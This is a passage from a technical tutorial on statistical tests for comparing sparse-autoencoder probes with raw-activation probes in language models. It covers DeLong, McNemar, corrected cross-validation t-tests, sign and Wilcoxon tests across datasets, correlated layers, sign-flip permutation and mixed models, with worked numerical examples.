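5. Divide the observed difference by it, and look up the p-value in a normal distribution.

The second step makes the comparison paired by using the same draws for both probes. Separate draws would lose the correlation and bring the standard error back to 0.045. In Robin and colleagues' experience, 2,000 draws determine only the first significant digit of an interval's limits, and a second digit requires 10,000. The method also fails when both probes rank every test example perfectly, because they then do so in every draw and the estimated standard error is zero.

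The *DeLong test* reaches nearly the same answer without resampling. For each positive example, it uses the share of negatives that score lower, with ties counting half. In the small spam example from the background section, the three spam emails have shares of 1, 1 and 1/2, and their average is the AUC, 5/6. For each negative example, it uses the share of positives that score higher: 2/3 and 1 for the two ordinary emails, which again average 5/6. To compare two probes, compute these shares for both and subtract them example by example. The standard error of the AUC difference is then

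SE = √( s₊² / n₊ + s₋² / n₋ )

where s₊² is the variance of the subtracted shares among the positives and s₋² the variance among the negatives. Examples that both probes rank alike add little to either variance, which is how the test benefits from pairing. *StAR*, a tool that applies the method to many classifiers at once, comes with a caveat from the test's inventors: an AUC computed this way is too low when the scores take only a few distinct values. That may affect a probe on one SAE feature, which gives the same score to every text where the feature is inactive.

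When two AUCs are strongly correlated, even a small difference between them can be highly significant. Robin and colleagues smoothed one ROC curve in two ways and compared each version with the original. One method lowered the AUC by 5.1 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.0006. The other lowered it by only 1.5 points, but its p-value was 0.0000006 because the smoothed curve followed the original more closely. So a p-value is a poor guide to how much better an SAE probe performs than a probe on raw activations.

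*McNemar's test* compares the accuracies of two probes, so it requires a cut-off that turns each score into a yes or a no. It uses only the examples that exactly one probe gets right. If there are 100 test emails, the SAE probe alone might be right on five and the raw probe alone on three. If the probes are equally accurate, each of these eight emails is equally likely to favour either probe, and a split at least as uneven as five to three happens 73% of the time. Only a split of eight to zero would be significant at the 5% level. When the two counts, b and c, are larger, the usual statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), which is significant at that level above 3.84.

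All three tests treat the trained probes as fixed. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* notes that the DeLong test assumes that both models are fixed and that the test sample is independent of their training data. A significant result means that this SAE probe outperforms this raw probe, but it does not show that training on SAE features would again produce the better probe with other training examples, which is usually the question in a study of SAEs.

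### Why t-tests over cross-validation folds are overconfident

When labelled data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation instead of a separate test set. They split the data into parts called folds, often ten, and train once for each fold, testing on the fold they left out. With ten folds, this gives ten paired differences, but running an ordinary t-test on them can be misleading.

The t-test assumes ten independent measurements, but any two of the ten training sets share eight-ninths of their examples. An accident of the data that favours one method will favour it in most folds. The folds then agree with one another more than ten separate experiments would, and the t-test mistakes this agreement for precision. If the fold results have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the average over J folds has a true variance of

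σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ) / J)

The variance observed between folds is, on average, only σ²(1 − ρ), and the t-test divides this by J. The test therefore leaves out the first term, which does not shrink as the number of folds grows.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured how often common tests on cross-validated results give false positives. They made two copies of a dataset, shuffled the labels of the same fraction of examples separately in each, and trained the same algorithm on both. Neither copy had a true advantage, so a test at the 5% level should have given a significant result 5% of the time. Over 420 scenarios, the two most popular tests did so about 19% of the time. When the cross-validation was repeated 30 times with new splits, as is often recommended for stability, the rate was 77%. The DeLong test, which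 they tried on cross-validated scores from one dataset, had similar rates of 21% and 77%. Of 210 papers in leading journals that used tests on cross-validated results and described them clearly, 97% ignored the dependence between folds.

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, propose a correction that needs no extra training:

t = d̄ / √( (1/J + n_test / n_train) · s² )

Here d̄ is the average difference, s² is the variance of the differences between folds, and n_test and n_train are the sizes of each test and training set. The ordinary t-test has only 1/J in the inner bracket. For ten folds, n_test / n_train is 1/9, so the corrected standard error is 45% larger. If the SAE probe leads by 0.010 on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.012, the ordinary test gives t = 2.6 and p = 0.03, and the corrected test gives t = 1.8 and p = 0.10. Repeating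 the ten-fold cross-validation 30 times, with the same average and standard deviation, would raise the ordinary t to 14 even though no emails had been added. The corrected standard error would stay above a third of the standard deviation, however many repetitions were run.

The term n_test / n_train is an educated guess, based on the assumption that a method's error on an example depends on the size of the training set and not on which examples are in it. In Nadeau and Bengio's simulations, the corrected test had a false positive rate close to the intended level or slightly below it, while the uncorrected test's rate was far above it. Zeng and colleagues prefer to estimate the correlation, so they change the cross-validation to repeatedly split the data into halves that yield independent results. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, cites Dietterich's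 earlier finding that McNemar's test is a good choice when an algorithm can be run only once. He adds that dependence between folds is not a problem when the conclusion rests on variation between separate datasets.

### When test examples come in groups

Test examples can also depend on one another. A team might write 20 spam emails and have a language model paraphrase each one five times, or cut a few dozen articles into hundreds of passages. If a probe misclassifies one paraphrase of an email, it will probably misclassify the other four, so the 100 paraphrases provide less evidence than 100 unrelated emails would.

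For an average over examples, such as accuracy, groups of m examples multiply the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation within a group. With five paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 3, so the 100 prompts are worth about 33. In a comparison of two probes, ρ is the correlation between their paired differences, which may be lower.

The remedy is to resample the groups. Each bootstrap sample contains 20 source emails drawn with replacement, along with all five paraphrases of each email drawn, for both probes. Delisle and Tan did this for some of their results. To test whether two SAEs agree on which features are important, they resampled 75 whole articles 1,000 times and ranked the features again each time. Another measurement used 65,535 tokens from only 87 articles, and they again resampled the articles.

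Another experiment in the same paper kept the groups fixed. It edited SAE features to change whether a model prefers "is" or "are" after a given subject, on up to 4,096 sentences built from templates, and its intervals come from resampling sentences within each group of templates. GPT-2 improved by 35.1 percentage points, with a narrow interval of 33.6 to 36.5. That interval reflects the uncertainty for new sentences from the same templates, and new templates could give a much wider range. Similarly, when a probe is tested with a single prompt wording, resampling cannot measure how the result would change with another wording.

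### Error bars in two SAE papers from 2026

Delisle and Tan study massive activations, a few enormous values that can put up to 99.9% of the variance of a layer's activations along one direction. SAEs trained with different seeds use different features to reconstruct this direction. Their remedy, bypass, removes the direction before training the SAE and adds it back afterwards. To test whether bypass affects probing, they trained five standard and five bypass SAEs on the middle layer of each of eight models, and fitted probes with 20 features on four text-classification tasks.

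Averaged over tasks and seeds, bypass changed accuracy by between −0.31 and +0.95 percentage points across the eight models. The 95% intervals, from resampling test examples, include zero for six of them. For Pythia-1.4B, which gained 0.95 points, the interval is 0.54 to 1.36. These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test examples. Training five SAEs makes the average steadier, but the intervals don't include variation between the SAEs or from the choice of training examples or tasks. The choice of tasks matters a good deal for Pythia-1.4B, whose accuracy rose by 3.13 points on AG News, a dataset of news topics, and by only about 0.2 on average over the other three tasks.

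The paper also compares standard SAE probes directly with raw probes. With the same averaging over tokens, raw probes did better on all eight models, by 4.9 to 7.3 points with 20 features and by 1.0 to 4.2 points with 100. Delisle and Tan give no intervals for these gaps, but their other intervals extend about half a point either way. Noise of roughly that size could not produce a five-point gap, but the smallest gaps at 100 features are less certain.

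*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) also compares two kinds of SAE. A standard encoder responds to both the direction and the length of an activation vector. Naihin and Stambler instead let the encoder learn how much length should count, and length had little effect after training. On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, top-1 probing accuracy (the accuracy of a probe on the single best feature), averaged over eight datasets, rose from 0.667 ± 0.003 to 0.808 ± 0.006 when all features shared one learned setting for length, and to 0.813 ± 0.013 when each feature had its own. The ± figures are standard deviations over three SAE training seeds.

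Seed variation cannot explain a gain of 0.146, which has a standard error of about 0.008 across the three seeds. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the true standard deviations could be six times as large, but even then the gain would be about three standard errors. The researchers also retrained the probes with five seeds, which changed accuracy by about 0.6 points.

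These error bars leave out the uncertainty from the test examples, which is probably too small to matter. With 1,000 test examples per dataset, for instance, the average accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.005. The error bars also leave out the effect of the choice of datasets and model, which is a more serious problem. The separate-setting version did better on seven of the eight datasets but worse on sentiment (0.880 against 0.915), and these per-dataset results come from a single seed. Without the two tasks that detect languages and programming code, the average gain falls from 14.6 points to 9.1. On Gemma 2 2B it is 3.4 ± 0.3 points. The small spread across seeds shows that the recipe gives consistent results on the same model and tasks, but it doesn't measure how much the gain changes on others.

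## What a record of mixed wins and losses shows

Researchers can measure how much a result varies across datasets by comparing the two probes on many datasets at a fixed layer. Each dataset gives one paired difference, and the differences usually include both wins and losses.

### Why the dataset is the sample

The claim that SAE features outperform raw activations is about classification tasks in general. The evidence for it is how the paired difference varies from task to task, so Demšar takes the number of datasets as the sample size. Doubling the spam test set makes the spam result more precise but adds no information about film reviews. He requires only that each score reliably estimate the method's performance on that dataset. These samples are small, usually well below 30 datasets and sometimes as few as five.

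The simplest summary is the average difference across datasets, but Demšar distrusts it. One excellent result can offset many poor ones, and the average is meaningful only if a one-point gain is worth about the same on every dataset. He makes an exception for sets of related problems, such as text-mining tasks with similar properties. Most probing studies are close to this exception, but their datasets can still differ greatly in difficulty.

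### Three tests for a list of paired differences

Three common tests start from the same list of differences, d₁ to d_N, one for each of N datasets, but use different amounts of the information in it.

The *sign test* uses only the number of wins. If the methods are equally good, each dataset is like a coin toss, and the probability of w or more wins for one given method is

P = [C(N, w) + C(N, w + 1) + … + C(N, N)] / 2^N

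where C(N, w) is the number of ways to choose w datasets out of N. Doubling P gives the two-sided p-value. Demšar splits ties evenly between the methods and drops one if their number is odd. The sign test does not require differences on a common scale or with any particular distribution. It does require independent datasets. Cai (2021), in *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test*, confirms that it remains valid when some datasets are much noisier than others.

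The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* also uses the order of the differences by size. It ranks them from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the wins and losses separately. If the methods are equally good, the two sums should be similar. A narrow loss counts for less than a wide one, but the largest difference gets the same rank however large it is. The test assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically.

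The *paired t-test* uses the actual sizes:

t = d̄ / (s / √N)

Here d̄ is the average difference and s the standard deviation of the differences. Because the test is based on the mean, it has the same problems as averages. With fewer than about 30 datasets, it also requires the differences to be roughly normally distributed, and Demšar points out that such a small sample is not enough to check this.

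He compared pairs of learning algorithms on 1,000 random selections of ten datasets from a pool of 40 to see how the tests behave on real results. The Wilcoxon test almost always rejected the null hypothesis more often than the t-test, and the sign test was much weaker than both. He recommends the Wilcoxon test unless there are many datasets or good reasons to expect a normal distribution. The experiment could not show which test was right more often, because the tests measure different things and the true answer was unknown.

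### Eight datasets at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* provides a real record small enough to work through by hand. It compares three inputs to a logistic regression probe, all from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, so the layer is the same for every dataset. The first input is the raw activations. The second is the code from a Top-K SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest features and sets the rest to zero. The third is the code from DL-FISTA, a sparse coding method. DL-FISTA has a dictionary of directions like an SAE's decoder, but it searches for a good code for each activation vector over 200 steps, while an SAE computes the code in one pass through an encoder.

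The scores are accuracies in per cent, averaged over three seeds. The last two columns give the paired differences in percentage points.

| Dataset | Raw probe | DL-FISTA minus raw | Top-K SAE minus raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, set 1 | 96.86 | +0.10 | −1.15 |
| Biographies, set 2 | 95.28 | +0.25 | −1.73 |
| Biographies, set 3 | 93.11 | +0.36 | −0.90 |
| Amazon reviews, product type | 91.55 | +0.34 | −1.90 |
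| Amazon reviews, sentiment | 96.80 | +0.17 | −1.35 |
| GitHub, programming language | 96.83 | −0.12 | −0.50 |
| AG News, topic | 94.55 | +0.38 | +0.07 |
| Europarl, language | 99.94 | −0.07 | −0.44 |
| Average | 95.62 | +0.18 | −0.99 |

DL-FISTA outperforms the raw probe on six of the eight datasets, and the Top-K SAE does worse than the raw probe on seven. The paper's conclusion that SAE codes never exceed raw activations doesn't hold on AG News, where the SAE narrowly wins.

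The three tests give these two-sided p-values:

| Test | DL-FISTA against raw | Top-K SAE against raw |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Wilcoxon | 0.055 | 0.016 |
| Paired t-test | 0.04 | 0.004 |

DL-FISTA's six wins and two losses are not unusual under the sign test. Two equally good methods would split eight datasets at least this unevenly 29% of the time. The Wilcoxon p-value is much lower because both losses are small. When the eight differences are ranked from smallest to largest, the losses come first and third, so their ranks add up to 4, while the ranks of the six wins add up to 32. There are 256 ways to assign signs to eight ranks. In 14 of them, the smaller of the two sums is 4 or less, so the p-value is 14/256, or 0.055.

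The t-test uses the average lead of 0.176 points and the standard deviation of 0.193, which give t = 2.58. It is the only one of the three tests to pass the 5% threshold for DL-FISTA, because the wins are all of moderate size. A larger win can make the t-test less favourable to a method. If DL-FISTA had won on AG News by 2.38 points instead of 0.38, its average lead would more than double, but the standard deviation would grow by a larger factor, and the p-value would rise to 0.18. The results of the other two tests would not change.

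The table also shows why it is a strong assumption that accuracy differences are comparable across datasets. On Europarl, the raw probe misclassifies 0.06% of examples and the DL-FISTA probe 0.13%, so a loss of 0.07 points in accuracy more than doubles the error rate. On Amazon product types, a gain of 0.34 points removes only 4% of the errors. The Wilcoxon test on accuracies ranks the Europarl difference as the smallest in the DL-FISTA column, whereas an analysis of relative error rates would rank it as the largest.

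The choice of test decides whether DL-FISTA's advantage is significant, so the researchers need to choose the test before they see the results. The test Demšar recommends would give a p-value of 0.055, which is weak evidence of a small gain. The choice matters less for the Top-K SAE, because even the sign test comes close to the significance threshold.

The sign test would be significant here according to Demšar's table of critical values, which lists seven wins out of eight as enough for a two-sided test at the 5% level. But the exact p-value is 18/256, or 0.07. The table also lists five wins out of five as enough, though the exact p-value is 0.0625. With so few datasets, it is safer to compute the exact p-value than to use the table.

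### Eight datasets from five sources

All of these p-values assume that the eight datasets are independent, but they are not. The tasks come from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which built 35 yes-or-no tasks from five collections of text. Three of the eight datasets involve identifying a person's profession from the same corpus of short biographies, with a different group of professions each time. Two more use the same Amazon reviews. If sparse codes happen to suit the style of the biographies, they will do better on all three biography datasets.

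Cai proves that the sign test rejects too often when observations are positively correlated, even if only two of them are. The effect can be large. If two methods are equally good and the eight datasets are independent, one method or the other will win on all eight in 0.8% of studies. If datasets from the same source always favoured the same method, there would be only five independent results, and one method would win on all eight datasets in 6.25% of studies.

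A simple remedy is to average the rows within each source and treat the five averages as the sample. For DL-FISTA, these are +0.24 for biographies, +0.26 for Amazon, −0.12 for GitHub, +0.38 for AG News and −0.07 for Europarl. DL-FISTA then wins on three of five sources, compared with six of eight rows. The sign test gives a p-value of 1, the Wilcoxon test 0.31 and the t-test 0.24, so the apparent evidence for DL-FISTA came largely from counting the biographies and Amazon rows as five independent results.

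For the Top-K SAE, which loses on four of the five sources, the p-values become 0.375, 0.125 and 0.07. With five sources, neither a two-sided sign test nor a two-sided Wilcoxon test can give a p-value below 2/32, or 0.0625, even if one method wins on all five. Either test therefore needs at least six independent sources to reach significance at the 5% level, and with exactly six, one method must win on every source.

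Averaging by source is somewhat too strict. The biography tasks involve different professions, so together they probably provide more evidence than one dataset, though less than three. Two or three rows per source are too few to estimate how much more. The p-values for eight and for five datasets are best read as optimistic and pessimistic versions of the same result.

Running the tests on all 35 tasks would make the same problem worse, because several tasks share the same texts and differ only in which class counts as positive. The paper's experiment on a second, smaller model, Pythia-70M, doesn't solve it either, because it uses the same eight datasets. DL-FISTA's average lead over the raw probe on Pythia-70M is 0.17 points, almost the same as on Gemma, which suggests that the gain is not specific to one model.

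More independent datasets would help far more than a better test. A sign test on eight datasets would almost never detect a method that truly wins on 60% of datasets, because such a method would win on all eight in fewer than 2% of studies. With 113 independent datasets, the number in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, the test would detect it about half the time.

### Why counting only significant wins makes matters worse

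Demšar considers it more reliable to count every win and loss than to test each dataset separately and count only the significant ones, even though many wins are within the noise. He imagines an algorithm that does better than its rival on each of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. Chance could explain any one of these wins, but it could not plausibly explain all 1,000. Counting only significant wins would give zero for both algorithms and miss this strong evidence of a difference.

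This practice is called vote counting in medicine and the social sciences. McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call it unacceptable in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers of medical evidence. If two studies find the same effect but only one is large enough to make it statistically significant, vote counting records one success and one failure.

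Counting wins and losses can become less reliable as results accumulate. Viechtbauer (2016) describes a common version, in which reviewers sort studies into significant gains, significant losses and non-significant results, and take the most frequent category as the overall conclusion. He cites Hedges and Olkin's finding that when the individual studies have low power, this rule fails to detect a true effect as the number of studies grows.

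Suppose the SAE probe has a true lead of 0.010 in AUC on every dataset, and each paired difference has a standard error of 0.009. As in the earlier example, each test then has a power of about 20%, so about 80% of results will be non-significant. With ten datasets, significant wins will outnumber all other results in 0.6% of studies. With 30 datasets, this falls to about 0.005%, because the observed share of significant wins tends to be closer to 20% when there are more datasets.

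A sign test on the same results counts every win, significant or not. The SAE probe has about an 87% chance of coming out ahead on any one dataset, so the sign test would detect its advantage in about 61% of studies with ten datasets and over 99% of studies with 30. The loss of power comes entirely from discarding the non-significant wins.

McKenzie and Brennan accept counts that use only the direction of each effect, but prefer methods that use its size and standard error when both are available. They also warn that vote counting often happens informally, in phrases such as "the majority of studies". A sentence like "SAE probes significantly outperform raw probes on 12 of 113 datasets" could lead readers to make the same mistake, since it omits how many of the other 101 results favoured each side.

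### When a study compares more than two methods

A study of SAEs often tests several designs against raw activations. For such cases, Demšar recommends first using the Friedman test, which ranks all the methods on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, the researcher compares pairs of methods by their average ranks, with

z = |R_A − R_B| / √( m(m + 1) / (6N) )

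where R_A and R_B are the average ranks of methods A and B, m is the number of methods and N the number of datasets.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object to this second step because the result of comparing A and B depends on which other methods are in the study. In one of their examples, A scores 50 on ten datasets and 80 on ten others, and B does the reverse, so the two are equal when compared on their own. Adding three more methods, two of which always rank above A but fall below B on the first ten datasets, makes the difference between the average ranks of A and B significant.

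Additional methods can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 datasets, the sign test detected B's advantage over A 94% of the time. After the researchers added three methods far better than both, the mean-rank test detected it less than 5% of the time. They also compared the same two classifiers on 54 real datasets within ten groups of four methods, and the difference was significant in seven groups but not in the other three.

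In the eight-dataset table, the formula gives z = 1.41 for the difference between DL-FISTA and the raw probe when they are the only methods compared. Adding the Top-K SAE lowers z to 1.25, although the scores of DL-FISTA and the raw probe are unchanged.

Comparing methods by rank can unintentionally favor a new SAE design. Suppose a paper compares raw activations with its new SAE and four weaker variants of it. On datasets where the raw probe wins, it ranks first and the new SAE second. On datasets where the new SAE wins, the variants may also beat the raw probe, leaving it sixth. The variants therefore make the new SAE's wins look larger than its losses. Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair with a Wilcoxon or sign test, which doesn't depend on the other methods, and then correcting for the number of pairs.

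### What a mixed record can mean

Even the right test shows only whether one method is better overall. A mixed record can arise in three ways, each with different consequences for someone choosing a probe.

| True state of affairs | Average difference | Spread between datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The methods are equally good | Near zero | No more than noise would produce |
| One method has a small, steady advantage | Above or below zero | No more than noise would produce |
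| The better method depends on the dataset | Any value, including zero | More than noise would produce |

The win count alone is not enough to distinguish a small, steady advantage from no advantage. A steady advantage of 0.1 points, measured with a standard error of 0.2, would produce a win on about 69% of datasets, or five or six out of eight. Two equally good methods would often produce a similar record.

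When the better method depends on the dataset, tests of the overall difference can miss large effects. In the example by Benavoli and colleagues, A and B differ by 30 points on each of 20 datasets, yet the sign test, the Wilcoxon test and the t-test all give a p-value of 1. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness audits for medical AI agents, similarly reports simulations in which McNemar's test had almost no power to detect an effect whose direction alternated from case to case.

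The sign test can favor the method that is truly better on fewer datasets. Nikolakopoulos (2020), in *Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence*, considers 12 studies whose true effects differ. Applied to probes, his most extreme case would be an SAE probe that is slightly better on seven datasets, with a 55% chance of winning each, and much worse on five, with a 5% chance of winning each. The sign test would then significantly favor the raw probe about 13% of the time and the SAE probe less than 0.1% of the time. He grants that the case is extreme and that one might question whether such a majority matters. A reader who cares about the average loss would probably accept a result in favor of the raw probe.

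To find out whether the true differences vary, researchers can compare the spread between datasets with the noise within them. Cochran's Q does this with a weighted sum of squares:

Q = Σ wᵢ (dᵢ − d̄_w)², where wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

SEᵢ is the standard error of the difference on dataset i, and d̄_w is the average of the differences, weighted by wᵢ. If all datasets have the same true difference, Q is about N − 1 on average and follows a chi-squared distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. A much larger value means the true differences vary.

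A random-effects model goes further and estimates how much they vary. It assumes that the true difference on each dataset is drawn from a distribution with mean μ and variance τ². A common estimate of the variance is

τ² = (Q − (N − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ² / Σwᵢ)

or zero if this is negative. Unlike Q, which grows with the precision of the experiments, τ is in the same units as the scores.

Both methods need accurate standard errors. For the eight-dataset table, the paper gives standard errors over three seeds. If the errors of the two probes are independent, Q for DL-FISTA against the raw probe is 12.0 with seven degrees of freedom (p = 0.10). But the raw probe's standard error on the first biography set is 0.00, which suggests that every seed used the same test examples and that the standard errors leave out the noise from choosing those examples.

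That noise isn't negligible. Each task has 1,000 test examples, and a row combines up to five tasks. If two probes disagree on 2% of 5,000 examples, the choice of examples alone contributes a standard error of about 0.2 points. Other noise is similar in size. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reran SAEBench's probing test on one SAE from the same layer of the same model, using five features per probe, and found a standard deviation of 0.3 points between seeds.

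Adding 0.2 points of test noise to each row (0.1 for Europarl, where both probes make very few errors) lowers Q for DL-FISTA from 12.0 to about 4.6. This is less than the seven expected from noise alone, and the estimate of τ² is zero. The weighted average difference is 0.05 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.11 to +0.20. The six wins and two losses can therefore be explained without assuming that sparse codes suit some datasets better than others. They are consistent with no difference or with a small, steady gain, but an interval that includes zero does not by itself show that the methods are equivalent. With eight datasets, Q would also miss moderate variation in the true differences.

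For the Top-K SAE, by contrast, Q is about 51 with the same allowance for test noise, far more than chance would produce. The random-effects average is a loss of 0.98 points, with a 95% interval from −1.49 to −0.47, and τ is about 0.66 points. The SAE probe is therefore worse on average, and its true deficit varies considerably from dataset to dataset. Like the earlier tests, this calculation treats the eight rows as independent, so the interval for the average is probably too narrow.

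When τ is this large, the average is a poor forecast for any one task. McKenzie and Brennan suggest also giving a prediction interval, which covers the likely true difference on a new dataset. For the Top-K SAE, the interval is roughly −2.7 to +0.8 points, so a small true win on the next dataset would not be surprising, even though the SAE probe is clearly worse on average.

The choice of weights also affects an average more when the true differences vary more. *Edgington's Combination Method for Two-Study Meta-Analysis* (2026) lists medical cases with only two studies each. In the most extreme case, one study found an effect of −0.4 and a smaller, less precise one found 8.8, with a Q of 122. An analysis that assumes a single true effect gives nearly all the weight to the precise study, so its average is −0.1, with an interval from −0.4 to 0.2. The random-effects average is 4.2, with an interval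 from −4.8 to 13.2. The first interval is misleadingly narrow, while the second is rightly wide because two conflicting studies are too few to estimate a general effect.

Jaljuli, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying replicability and consistency in systematic reviews*, propose reporting how well the direction of an effect replicates across studies alongside any average. Their method makes no assumption about how the true effects are distributed. For probes, it would help distinguish an advantage that recurs across sources from an average that depends on one unusual dataset. If SAE features win against raw activations on some kinds of task and lose on others, the useful next step is to use the task's properties to predict where they will win, then test that prediction on new datasets.

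## Why layers do not count as independent trials

A layer sweep also produces a record of wins and losses across layers. Suppose a team probes all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, averages the paired differences over its datasets at each layer, and finds that SAE features beat raw activations at 19 layers. A sign test over layers gives p = 0.03. That p-value is far too small because the test assumes the 26 results are independent, when they are close to repeated measurements of a single result.

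The team uses the same training and test examples from the same datasets at every layer. If the sample happens to contain emails that suit SAE features, it helps the SAE probe at both layer 10 and layer 11. The inputs overlap too, since each layer usually adds little to the residual stream and passes the rest on. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to predict a model's errors beyond what its confidence already predicts. In Mistral 7B, the three best candidate layers scored within 0.0006 of one another, at about 0.313. The top three differed by less than 0.015 in every model tested.

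### The effective number of layers

Correlated layers inflate the variance of an average just as paraphrased test prompts do, by a factor of 1 + (L − 1)ρ, where L is the number of layers and ρ the average correlation between two of them. The number of independent layers that would give the same precision is therefore

L_eff = L / (1 + (L − 1)ρ)

With L = 26 and ρ = 0.8, L_eff is 26/21, or about 1.2. Adding layers barely increases L_eff, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ. A model with 80 layers and the same correlation would also have about 1.2 effective layers.

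Medical and educational researchers use the same factor for patients in the same practice or students in the same class. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations within such groups between 0 and 0.20. Even at a correlation of 0.20, 26 layers would count as only about 4.3 independent trials.

Here ρ is the correlation between paired differences, which can be much lower or higher than the similarity of the activations. Researchers can estimate ρ by correlating the columns of the grid across datasets. In the invented grid from the background section, with six datasets and five layers, ρ is about 0.85. The five layers then count as 1.1 independent layers, and the 30 cells as about seven independent results.

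A simple model shows what correlation does to a count of wins. Let the difference at layer l, in units of its standard deviation, be

d_l = √ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · e_l

where Z is a piece of luck that all layers share and e_l is luck that belongs to one layer. Both average zero, so neither method is better. With ρ = 0.8, a modest shared stroke of luck, Z = 0.5, gives the SAE probe an 84% chance of winning at each layer, or about 22 wins out of 26. In this model, one method or the other wins at least 19 layers about 78% of the time. One of them wins at all 26 layers about a third of the time.

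### Averaging over layers before testing

The simplest valid analysis is to average each dataset's differences over all layers and apply a t-test or Wilcoxon test to the averages. Each dataset then contributes only one number, so the correlation between layers no longer invalidates the test.

In the invented grid, the six averages are +0.001 for spam, −0.005 for film reviews, −0.022 for grammar, +0.006 for news topics, +0.007 for toxic comments and −0.002 for programming languages. Their mean is −0.0025 with a standard error of 0.0043, so the t-test gives p = 0.59. This tests the average-layer claim. To test a fixed-layer claim, the team would instead use the one column it had named in advance.

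A team with a single dataset can still run a paired bootstrap on the layer average if it uses the same resampled test examples at every layer. The result applies only to that dataset's task.

### Flipping the signs of whole rows

A permutation test works on the whole grid and needs no formula for the correlation. If the two methods are interchangeable, swapping the labels "SAE" and "raw" on one dataset gives a result that was just as likely as the observed one. The swap reverses the sign of every difference in that dataset's row.

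1. Choose a statistic before looking at the results, such as the average of all cells.
2. Compute it on the real grid.
3. Toss a coin for each dataset, and on tails reverse the sign of its entire row.
4. Compute the statistic on the altered grid.
5. Repeat for every possible pattern of signs, or for several thousand random ones.
6. The p-value is the share of grids, including the real one, whose statistic is at least as far from zero as the real value.

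Flipping the signs of a whole row together preserves the correlation between layers. The invented grid has six rows, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of flips. In 48 of them the average is at least as far from zero as −0.0025, which gives p = 0.75. Flipping each of the 30 cells separately would destroy the correlation and give a p-value of about 0.28, which overstates the evidence.

*Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) sets out the conditions for this kind of test in brain imaging, where neighbouring points of an image are correlated much as layers are. The units whose signs the test flips must be independent. Their errors must be symmetric around zero but need not be normally distributed, and some datasets may be noisier than others. Symmetry can fail if SAE features bring small gains on most datasets and large losses on a few.

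Datasets can also depend on each other. Three datasets built from the same biographies, for example, should flip together as one block. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, exclude any rearrangement that would break the dependence in the original data. This leaves fewer patterns, which raises the smallest possible p-value, as with the sign test.

The sign-flip test works with any statistic, including the number of layers where SAE features lead. A team using that count would average the real grid over datasets, count the layers where SAE features lead, and see how often row-flipped grids give a count at least as lopsided. Recording the largest layer result in each row-flipped grid also corrects for searching across layers. In a study of brain recordings, *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, a sign-flip test had markedly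 more power than the permutation test that researchers in that field had been using.

### Depth bins fixed in advance

Averaging over the whole model discards any pattern across depth, but grouping layers into depth bins preserves a coarse version of it. Researchers choose the bins before seeing the scores, average each dataset's differences within each bin, and then test each bin across datasets, correcting for the number of bins. Five bins require five tests instead of one for each of 26 layers.

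Researchers should set the boundaries between layer bins independently of the experiment's results, because drawing them around a run of wins will produce a winning bin. They can divide the model's depth equally or use earlier research to choose the boundaries. *ScopeSAE* (2026) restricts its search in a small Llama model to layers 3 to 11, from about one-quarter to three-quarters of the way through, citing an earlier finding that early layers mainly assemble words from tokens, while deeper ones contribute more directly to predicting the next token.

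In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) grouped layers into five bins of roughly equal depth. They asked language models to name as many animals as possible, 100 times per model with different random seeds. Like people, the models name several related animals, such as sea creatures, and then switch to another category. To see which animals a model was ready to name, they used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates the activations at a middle layer into the words the model is inclined to produce.

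The study compared two possible predictors of a switch: how many animals from the current category remained among the 25 words most active in the lens, and how many unnamed animals the category had left in total. For each seed and each depth bin, it correlated both quantities with switching and tested whether the first correlation was more negative than the second.

The unit of replication was the seed, so each of the 100 lists contributed one number per bin, however many layers the bin held. This design supports conclusions about new lists from the same model and prompt. A general claim about SAE features on classification tasks would need the same design with datasets in place of seeds.

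### Fitting a mixed model

A mixed model estimates the overall advantage and its change across layers at the same time. It describes each score as a sum:

score = method + layer + method × layer + dataset + method × dataset + noise

The layer term allows for some layers being better for both probes, and the dataset term allows for some tasks being harder for both. The method-by-layer term, called an interaction, allows for the gap between the probes differing from layer to layer.

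The last term before the noise deserves care. Some datasets suit SAE features at every layer, and the method-by-dataset term captures this. A term for dataset difficulty alone would not, since difficulty is the same for both probes and cancels when one subtracts their scores. After that subtraction, the model for the paired difference on dataset i at layer l is

d_il = β + γ_l + u_i + e_il

Here β is the average advantage of SAE features, γ_l the departure from that average at layer l, u_i the departure for dataset i, and e_il the remaining noise. The dataset effects u_i are random because the datasets stand in for all the tasks the team might have chosen. The layer effects γ_l are fixed because the layers are specific parts of one model and the team does not want to generalise to other layers.

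For the invented grid, the output is:

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Average advantage, β | −0.0025, standard error 0.0043, p = 0.59 |
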